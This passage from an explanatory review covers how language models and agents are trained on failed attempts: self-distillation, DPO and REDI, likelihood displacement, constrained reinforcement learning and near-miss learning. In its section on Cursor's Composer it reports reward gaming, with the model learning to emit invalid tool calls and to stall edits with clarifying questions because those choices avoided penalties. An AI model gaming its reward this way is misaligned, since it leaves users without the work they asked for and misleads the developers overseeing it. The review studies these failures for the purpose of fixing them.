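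| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, retry training did clearly worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

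But the judge had nearly 30 times as many parameters as the learner. Its critiques may have passed on knowledge of how to solve the problems, as a stronger teacher's solutions would, and a comparison with GRPO can't rule this out.

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, avoided this problem by having the model explain its own attempts. After each software task, Qwen3.5-4B wrote about a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, and any correction. The model then trained only on the text of these explanations, without a reward.

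After 20 updates, the model trained on explanations solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, up from 44.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The difference is only six problems, so it is safer to call the two methods equally accurate. The difference in time is clearer, since training on explanations reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

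Some evidence also suggests that learning to explain changed how the model acts. Another model labelled the steps in a set of old attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates on explanations, 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones had become more likely, compared with 44% and 45% after ten GRPO updates. However, the model explained both its successes and its failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much it learned from failures alone.

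### When no attempt succeeds

Explanations should be most valuable when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has nothing to compare. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on one hard programming problem at a time. The model attempted the problem, SDPO updated its weights using the error messages, and the model tried again.

On nine problems that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping past feedback in the prompt. Before training, the teacher could hardly solve any of the hard problems even with feedback. But it could still improve parts of an attempt, and over many updates these improvements sometimes led to a solution. The sample is small, though, and includes only problems that at least one of the methods solved.

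Raw error messages helped much less when models trained on many problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO deteriorated when the model made only one attempt per problem, which left no successful attempt to show the teacher. They argue that an error message typically shows a symptom but not the decision that caused it. In their method, the model writes a diagnosis of the failure, then adds any general lesson to a "playbook" that it keeps throughout training. The teacher sees both the diagnosis and the playbook.

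One of their tests asks for programs, in a small specialised language, that accept a tape of coloured symbols if it contains a given pattern. In a worked case, the pattern was BRBR:

1. The first program referred to a state that didn't exist, and passed no tests.
2. The second rejected any tape that began with another colour, and passed 84% of tests. The model noted that it should skip such symbols.
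3. The third skipped them but looped forever when the tape ran out, and passed 96%. The model noted that an empty tape needs a different rule.
4. The fourth passed every test.

On this task, Qwen3-4B solved 0.4% of test problems before training, 1% after SDPO and 35.8% after training with diagnoses and the playbook. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On a task that simulates bouncing objects, accuracy rose from 1% with SDPO to 4.25%.

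Zhang and colleagues also removed the method's components one at a time. On the tape task, the full method passed 77% of tests. Removing the diagnoses lowered this to 51%, and removing either the playbook or the store of successful programs lowered it to about 60%. So the model learned from failures at first, and also from successes once they appeared. On the easier bouncing-object task, performance declined later in training, and Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO when successes become common.

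Retry training can also turn failures into successes. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model attempt a task, reflect on the feedback and try again, then trains it to produce the better attempt without the reflection. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restarts from the turn where the model thinks it went wrong. The purchasing agent would keep its search and price comparison, go back to the choice of supplier with the advice "stay under $50", and continue from there. Training removes the advice and updates only the part after the restart. Like step labels from continuations, R3L needs an environment that can return to an earlier state.

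R3L improves results, but reflection doesn't always account for most of the gain. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, R3L reached an average reward of 0.93 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.72 for GRPO. Without reflection it still reached 0.89, probably because R3L also gives successes about three times their usual weight. On GSM8K, by contrast, about two thirds of the gain disappeared without reflection. Shi and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed longer training before its diagnoses became useful. With a 7-billion-parameter model, retries beat the original attempt 74% of the time on ALFWorld and 37% on WebShop.

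Light and colleagues claim that a model can learn a task from explanations alone after failing it 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, it solved one such task 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. But the initial success rate may not have been zero, since a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. Their result on a third task is more convincing because the model went from 2 successes in 64 attempts to a success rate of 12%.

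A model may learn more from a stronger model's failed attempts than from its own. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show the model they are training a stronger model's wrong solution to a hard problem and ask it to find and repair the error. They phase out these prompts during training until the model attempts every problem directly. Adding this method to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 37.0% to 42.4%.

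The model benefited little from reflecting on its own failures, and the failures of weaker models made it worse. Bi and colleagues found that the stronger model's solutions stayed correct for longer before going wrong, and that the model benefited from both the correct part and the error. Some of what it learned was therefore how to begin a good solution, rather than why one failed.

### Quoting a failure can make it more likely

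Putting a failed attempt in a model's context can make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated tool calls. After a failed call, most agent software adds the exact call and its error message to the transcript. Among four candidate calls, the average probability that the models assigned to the failed one was 0.06 before it appeared in the transcript and 0.54 afterwards.

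When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded, 83% of the effect remained, so the models weren't simply misreading the error. Language models tend to copy text they have just seen, and in these models that tendency outweighed the error message. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

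Deleting the failure altogether was worse. In a trial with a half-billion-parameter model, it raised exact repeats from 31% to 80% of failed actions. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it made the same mistake when it faced the same context again. Preventing the model from writing a failed call again cut repeats to 8%, but the model didn't solve any more tasks.

Gumaan tested no larger models, and the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. But Hübotter and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-8B. When they added the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt, alongside the feedback and a successful attempt, the share of the teacher's own answers that produced the same output as the failed attempt rose from 10.1% to 30.0%. The trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Copying is a particular problem for self-distillation, because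 a teacher biased towards the failed attempt will give high probability to the tokens it is supposed to correct.

Stronger models may handle quoted failures better. Those in *DecompGym* had their failed programs in context when they retried, and most retries worked. For a small model, or for any teacher in self-distillation, describing the failure seems safer than quoting it. The purchasing agent's context could then contain "the last order was $2 over the limit" without the checkout command that placed the order.

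## Whether to train on stored failures or throw them away

Long training projects leave large stores of old attempts from earlier versions of the model, stronger models and users. Offline learning means training on such a store without collecting new attempts. A model can imitate the stored successes, but it is less obvious what to do with the failures. Developers who train small models on the solutions of larger ones usually throw the failures away.

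There are good reasons to throw failures away. Imitation is stable because its loss, −log π(y), can't fall below zero, and the updates shrink as the model learns the text. When a model is trained to make a text less likely, the loss is log π(y), which can fall forever. Discarding a failed attempt also avoids penalizing the correct steps in it.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model loses when training ignores its failures in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. Their simplest method, RAFT, samples four answers to each mathematics problem, trains the model to imitate the correct ones, and repeats. RAFT++ adds clipping and another correction that PPO and GRPO use when they make several updates from one batch of attempts. Reinforce is the basic policy gradient, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Reinforce-Rej does the same but drops the group of answers to a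 problem if they all got the same score, as DAPO does. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent.

| Method | Failures used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | None | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | In mixed groups | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | In mixed groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

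GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Reinforce, which penalises every failure, did worse than RAFT++ on both. Removing groups in which every attempt failed helped Reinforce more than any other change, and GRPO already ignores those groups. Feng and colleagues did gain something from such groups, but they graded the failures against each other. Penalising all failures equally may therefore do harm even where graded penalties help.

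Discarding failures did hurt performance later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failures keep the model exploring. Loosening the clipping limit on increases in probability also helped RAFT++ keep more of its entropy and do better late in training, even without failures.

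### Bad steps inside good answers

The main argument for keeping failures is that a success doesn't show which of its steps mattered. If the purchasing agent reloads a page four times and then buys the $48 part, imitating that run teaches it to reload pages.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found this problem in mathematics, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. Training a model on its own correct solutions worked as well as training it on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. But when the researchers added more of the model's own correct solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

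The researchers suspected that the problem was steps that were wrong or irrelevant but happened to precede a right answer. To test this, they inserted more such steps into the correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals.

A failure can help to expose such steps if training compares it with a success. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first designed for human preferences between two answers. Its loss is

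$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model widens the gap between the two answers beyond the gap in the frozen copy. A larger β holds the model closer to that copy. ETO, a 2024 method for agents, applies the same loss to whole trajectories, pairing an agent's failed attempt with an expert's success at the same task.

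Setlur and colleagues found that training on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions gave no improvement over imitation, even after they tuned β. Such training makes every step of the right solution more likely and every step of the wrong one less likely, even the sound ones. To find the step that caused the failure, they used continuations from each step, as *Math-Shepherd* does, and cut each wrong solution off at the first step where the chance of success reached its lowest value. They then used the shortened solution as the worse answer in the pair.

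Training on these pairs worked as well as imitating solutions to eight times as many problems. Imitating the models' own successes accounted for a factor of two, so the failures added a factor of about four. The eightfold figure leaves out the computation spent on continuations. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still informative because the same kind of failure was valuable in one kind of pair and useless in the other.

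### Learning from a stronger model's discarded failures

*Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used failures that were already in a public collection of solutions. The collection's makers had sampled a strong "teacher" model on each problem until it got the answer right, which left wrong solutions to many of the problems. From this collection, the researchers took 78,000 correct solutions and 53,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

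Their method, Reinforcement Distillation or REDI, first has a small model imitate the correct solutions. It then trains on the pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{REDI}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. There is no frozen copy. The weight α sets how strongly training penalises failures, and 0.8 worked best. The table gives the accuracy of models with 1.5 billion parameters, in percent.

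| Training | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 3 passes through the data | 76.7 | 41.9 |
| Imitation, 3 passes, then DPO | 81.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitation, 3 passes, then REDI | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| Imitation, 5 passes | 80.4 | 45.8 |
| Imitation, 5 passes, then REDI | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek's own small model, 800,000 examples | 83.2 | 48.6 |

REDI seems to add 6.4 points after three passes of imitation, but two more passes of imitation add 3.9 points without using any failures. A fairer comparison starts after five passes, when imitation has levelled off, and REDI then adds 3.7 points. Much of that gain probably comes from the failures, because accuracy tended to fall when Xu and colleagues lowered α, the weight on failures, to 0.5 or 0.2. The choice between DPO and REDI makes less difference, about one point.

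Setting α below 1 is meant to keep training stable. With α = 1 and a high learning rate, accuracy on MATH-500 rose quickly to about 81% and then collapsed, as the model's probabilities for right and wrong solutions both fell sharply. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, accuracy did not collapse. In DPO, a small β similarly gave the best accuracy but made collapse more likely.

### When a good answer falls with a bad one

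DPO can make right solutions less likely, even though its loss is designed to favour them. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers, and that gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Stored failures make the danger worse. A mistake in fresh attempts disappears once the model stops making it, but a stored one stays in the data, and each pass penalises it again. With a loss like REDI's, the penalty grows as the text becomes less likely. Before weighting, a step of size 1 lowers a token's logit by 0.4 if its probability is 0.6, and by 0.999 if its probability is 0.001.

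This does harm mainly because similar answers share most of their weights. Suppose a model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and training can adjust only one number, how negative the answer should be. On this scale "Yes" counts as −1, "No" as 1 and "Never" as 2. Training can favour "No" over "Never" only by making the answer less negative, so one training step changes the logits as follows.

| Answer | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
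|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.47 |
| No (preferred) | 0.80 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | −2 | 0.02 |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But "No" has lost more than a third of its probability, and all the probability that "No" and "Never" lost has gone to "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single question to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training the model to favour one refusal over another made refusals in general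 less likely. The model had written both answers itself, so displacement doesn't require text from elsewhere.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly, and they propose a score to measure this similarity. Pairs in which the worse answer was longer tended to have the riskiest scores. This may partly explain why cutting wrong solutions short helped Setlur and colleagues.

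Displacement is especially harmful in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to make models worse at math, and that only a few answers to a problem are correct. When a correct answer loses probability, then, most of it will go to wrong answers.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) showed that GRPO, which trains on fresh attempts, can also leave the probability of correct answers almost unchanged or lower it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a severe form of this problem in agents that answer questions with a search engine. According to its analysis, a wrong attempt does the most damage when the model assigns it a low probability and represents it much like a right one. After 140 updates, about 60% of wrong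 attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a right attempt, and the penalty for the whole attempt also applied to that search. Shortly before training collapsed, a single update made the correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Filter the pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but above that the rate dropped again.
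- Add an imitation term for the better answer. This prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised the rate less than filtering did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports better results than this from MixDPO, which keeps the difficult pairs and uses a curriculum to train on them.
- Protect particular tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability falls sharply, and adds a term to limit them. Deng and colleagues add a penalty only when an action has become less likely, and apply it only to the tokens responsible. Their average scores were 37% to 45% higher than ordinary GRPO's in relative terms, although some of that gain comes simply from avoiding collapse.
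- Change the loss itself. REDI's lower weight on failures is the simplest version. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the measure of distance from the frozen copy.

### Using a failure without penalising it

Other methods avoid the danger by never lowering a failure's probability. One method labels the failure and trains the model to imitate it under that label. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, did this with a robot model at the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it on human demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and corrections by people who took over when the robot went wrong.

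A second model estimates how many steps remain until success, and learns to give failed attempts a very low value. If an action improves the estimate by more than a set threshold, the robot model's input for that action includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label, and good movements in a failed attempt can get it too. The robot model learns to predict every action from the camera images, the instruction and this label, so bad movements teach it what the negative label means. When the robot is in use, its operators set the label to positive.

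On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. It also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. A version of PPO trained on the same data did much worse. But the training also included new successes and human corrections, so these results don't show how much the failures contributed. The label also doesn't solve the problem of luck that Paster and colleagues described, because a reckless movement that happens to work still improves the estimate.

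Labelling each action rather than the whole attempt may be important. In Ding's experiments on website tasks, training on whole attempts marked as failed worked worse than training on successes alone.

Another approach keeps the error but adds its correction. The purchasing agent's record might show it putting the $52 part in the basket, noticing the total and swapping that part for the $48 one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Physics of Language Models*, using school-style mathematics problems written by a program. Before some solution steps, the program began a step that wasn't yet possible, inserted a marker meaning "go back" and then continued correctly.

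They pretrained models on these solutions and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions. When the program inserted an error with a probability of one half, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose from 78% to 94%, even though these models trained on fewer problems. Models trained with an error probability of 20% still made few errors, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Excluding the errors from the loss was generally unnecessary.

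Ye and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less compute. The internal states of a model trained on error-free solutions already indicated many of its mistakes. They used these signals to make the model back up and try again, but accuracy rose only from 78% to about 80%. Correcting errors seems to be a separate skill from detecting them, and hard to add after pretraining. LoRA training on solutions with errors and corrections didn't significantly improve a model pretrained without errors. Training all of its weights worked, but took about as much compute as pretraining.

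This may not carry over well to real failures. The program chose its errors at random, so no particular error became likely. A real model tends to repeat the same mistakes, and imitation could reinforce them. Most stored failures also end without a correction. Ye and colleagues found that they could make data nearly as good without any real failures, by copying a later step of a correct solution to an earlier point.

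In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) use failures only to decide what else to train a model on. After a GRPO run, they search the model's attempts for short phrases that predict failure. For a small model on GSM8K, these were phrases of self-correction. Attempts containing "there's a mistake" succeeded only 6% of the time. For stronger models on harder problems, the phrases named operations, such as "the inverse of A". During GRPO, the small model's training accuracy rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of its attempts containing self-correction phrases stayed between 5% and 7%.

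Wang and Chen then retrieve passages containing these phrases from public pretraining text, train the original model on 35 million tokens of them, and repeat the GRPO run. As a control, they retrieve the same amount of text with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text did better than the control in 10 of 11 settings, but some of the control text made models worse. In the GSM8K test with three runs per method, accuracy was 38.2% with targeted text, 36.2% with the control and 37.4% with no extra text. The gain over no extra text was 0.8 points, and results varied by about a point between runs.

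The method seems to work better for missing skills than for bad habits. Before the extra pretraining, Qwen3-4B failed in all 56 attempts that mentioned "the inverse of A". Afterward, about half of such attempts succeeded, though the phrase had also become 40 times as common and may have appeared in easier problems. The small model wrote "Let's recheck" almost four times as often as before, but its success rate after doing so rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Wang and Chen accept that they can't attribute the accuracy improvement to the repaired weak spots alone.

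### What happened when Cursor discarded some failures

Discarding failures can also change what a model learns to do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

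Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. At first, Cursor discarded the examples that contained an invalid call, so invalid calls were the only kind of failure that never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail.

A model can come to make more broken calls without planning to. If honest attempts at a hard task mostly fail, most updates make them less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to the broken call. When broken calls are thrown out of the training data, no update makes them less likely, so their share grows. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping them in the data as negative examples.

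RAFT also discards failures, but it doesn't give the model an incentive to make broken calls. It trains only on successes, so a broken call has no advantage over any other failure. Cursor's training penalised some failures and dropped others, and the model's behaviour determined which were dropped.

In a second case, which involved no discarded data, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. A bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function, asking more questions never stopped being advantageous. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop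 it.

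## The view that violations and near misses need a signal of their own

An attempt that buys nothing and the $52 order both score 0, but the workshop would much rather have the first. After buying nothing, the agent can still try again, while in placing the order it spent money it had no permission to spend. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, therefore keep two scores, with a reward for reaching the goal and a cost for breaking a limit. The purchasing agent might get a reward of 1 for ordering a part that fits, at any price, and a cost of 1 for spending more than $50.

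A trainer could also keep one score and give the over-budget order −1. But then someone has to decide in advance how bad a violation is compared with a missed goal, which is usually harder than deciding how often violations are acceptable.

### Maximising reward under a limit

The constrained problem, known formally as a constrained Markov decision process, is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

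where π is the policy, J_R is its expected reward, J_C is its expected cost and d is the limit. If a violation costs 1 and happens at most once per attempt, J_C is the violation rate, and d = 0.02 allows violations in 2% of attempts.

The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

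This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a violation in units of reward. The trainer improves the policy at the current price, measures the violation rate Ĵ_C, and then adjusts the price with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 2%, an observed violation rate of 5% and a step size of 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.3. If the rate then drops to 1%, λ falls by 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this approach as often the most practical.

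Real training runs don't always follow this arithmetic. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each update, so the first change in λ is the same size whether the violation rate is 5% or 50%. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points this out and reports that the multiplier had a negligible effect in its experiments. So even when a method has a constraint in its formula, its safety gains can come from something else.

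### Why a fixed penalty is hard to choose

Suppose a purchasing agent could behave in four ways. The last three columns give the reward minus the penalty times the violation rate.

| Behaviour | Reward | Violation rate | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.4 | Penalty 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.10 | 30% | 0.04 | −0.02 | −14.9 |
| Skilled but hasty | 0.90 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.78 | −14.1 |
| Skilled and careful | 0.80 | 2% | 0.796 | 0.792 | −0.2 |
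| Buys nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.2 is too small because the hasty agent still scores best, while at 50 even the careful agent would score higher by buying nothing. A penalty of 0.4 puts the careful agent first, but the beginner then scores worse than an agent that buys nothing, so training could teach the beginner to stop ordering before it has learned to order well.

An adjustable multiplier can lead to the same mistake. With a step size of 10, a 30% violation rate would raise it by 2.8 in one update. If the agent then stops buying, violations stop too, and the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update until buying again earns more reward than it loses in penalties. The agent can recover as long as it still places an occasional order.

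### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to compare a chatbot's responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and to label each response as safe or harmful. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and used the harm comparisons and the labels to train a cost model to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. The zero point is important because comparisons alone show only which response is worse, and the multiplier depends on whether the model is within the limit.

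Even people seem to find it awkward to combine helpfulness and safety in one score. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 were too high, so training improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4, as judge, still rated the results of the adjustable multiplier higher.

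After three rounds of training, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the responses more helpful. Each round brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so only part of the improvement came from the multiplier. The models are old, but researchers still use the released reward and cost models, for example in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

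Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they constrained the average cost instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that their method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge to the best solution, but they also constrain the average cost.

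For agents that use tools, separate labels may not be enough. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train agents for safety, helpfulness or both. Across all the trained models, safer models were less helpful, and the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.77). Training for both only produced another point on that line, even though the data included actions that were both safe and helpful. This shows that safety and helpfulness can still conflict when the training data scores both. It doesn't refute constrained training, because DPO has no limit or multiplier.

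### Constraints in GRPO

A separate cost can make some groups useful for training even when every attempt fails. Suppose none of eight attempts orders a part that fits, and one of them also spends $52 on the wrong part. With only a pass-or-fail reward, this group produces no update in GRPO. If the costs are also standardised within the group, the overspending attempt gets a cost advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Subtracting these with a multiplier of 0.3 gives the overspending attempt a total advantage of −0.79 and each of the others +0.11. The update discourages overspending but doesn't help the agent find the right part. If all eight attempts overspend, their costs are equal and there is no update, however large the multiplier.

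In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that if the trainer combines reward and costs into one number before standardising it, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other limit. They therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

They tested this on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The benchmark's overall score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise it reflects qualities such as progress and comfort. The constrained methods aimed to avoid each of the first three failures 99% of the time. The table gives results on real scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

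| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| GRPO with tuned fixed weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| PPO with constraints | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| GRPO with constraints, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
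| GRPO with constraints, standardised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Training with GRPO on the overall score made that score worse, as the car made more progress but caused more collisions. With constraints, the car made somewhat less progress and broke the rules less, which is strong evidence for separate signals in this setting. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, PPO with constraints did slightly better than the best version of GRPO, so the advantage comes more from the constraints than from any one algorithm.

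However, the best version of GRPO still stayed on the drivable area only 92.8% of the time, well short of 99%. The limit influenced the model's behaviour but didn't guarantee compliance. Girgis and colleagues also found that a limit can act as an allowance. In a simple grid game, they permitted the agent to step on lava 1% of the time, and during training its violation rate rose towards 1%. This is the correct solution to the mathematical problem, since taking a permitted risk can earn extra reward, but a workshop that sets a $50 limit probably means that it should never be exceeded.

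### Predicting a violation before it happens

Limits of this kind cover the total cost of an attempt. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects, they can't guarantee safety at each point along the way. A safety critic addresses this by estimating, for each state and action, the chance of a later violation:

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

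Here c_t is 1 if state s_t breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later violations less weight. If γ is 1 and seven of eight continuations from a basket containing the $52 part end with the agent paying, the risk at the basket is about 0.88, although the agent hasn't yet broken any limit.

The critic can learn this from stored attempts. A violation raises the estimate for the step before it, which raises the estimate for the step before that. A single violation can therefore raise the estimates for a series of earlier states, including states that other attempts passed through safely.

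In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic for robots in this way before the robots attempted their tasks. For navigation tasks, they deliberately steered the agent into the nearest obstacle to produce violations. Once a task begins, a task policy proposes actions that pursue the goal. If the critic rates a proposal as too risky, a recovery policy, whose only objective is to lower the risk, acts instead. The task policy trains as if its own proposal had caused what happened next, which teaches it that risky proposals don't lead toward the goal.

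In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times as high. Most of the rival methods used a critic trained on the same stored violations, so much of this advantage probably came from the separate recovery policy. But on a task of lifting a block without toppling others, Recovery RL did much worse without the stored violations, and 1,000 stored steps were enough for good results.

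Predicting a violation accurately doesn't always prevent it. In most of these tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the robot broke a limit. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* argues that, for agents generally, the main benefit comes from knowing when not to intervene.

### Winston's near misses

The idea that an almost-right example is especially informative is much older than these methods. In the MIT thesis *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Patrick Winston taught a program to recognise structures made of toy blocks. For Winston, a near miss was an example that was wrong in only one respect. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the program learned what an arch is:

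1. The teacher showed it an arch, with one block resting on two upright blocks. The program stored a description of the blocks and how they were related.
2. The teacher showed it a similar structure in which the uprights touched, and labelled it "not an arch". The main difference was the contact, so the program added a rule that the uprights must not touch.
3. The teacher showed it blocks in which the uprights didn't support the top block, again labelled "not an arch". The program added a rule that they must.
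4. The teacher showed it an arch with a wedge on top, labelled "an arch". The program replaced "brick" in its description with "prism", the smallest class it knew that included both shapes.

Each near miss taught the program a definite rule, which Winston (2010) presents in *Lecture 15* as an example of one-shot learning. If the teacher had shown it a heap of blocks instead, the program would have found dozens of differences and had no way to tell which one mattered. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) reports that adding near misses also improved a later program that learned concepts from sketches.

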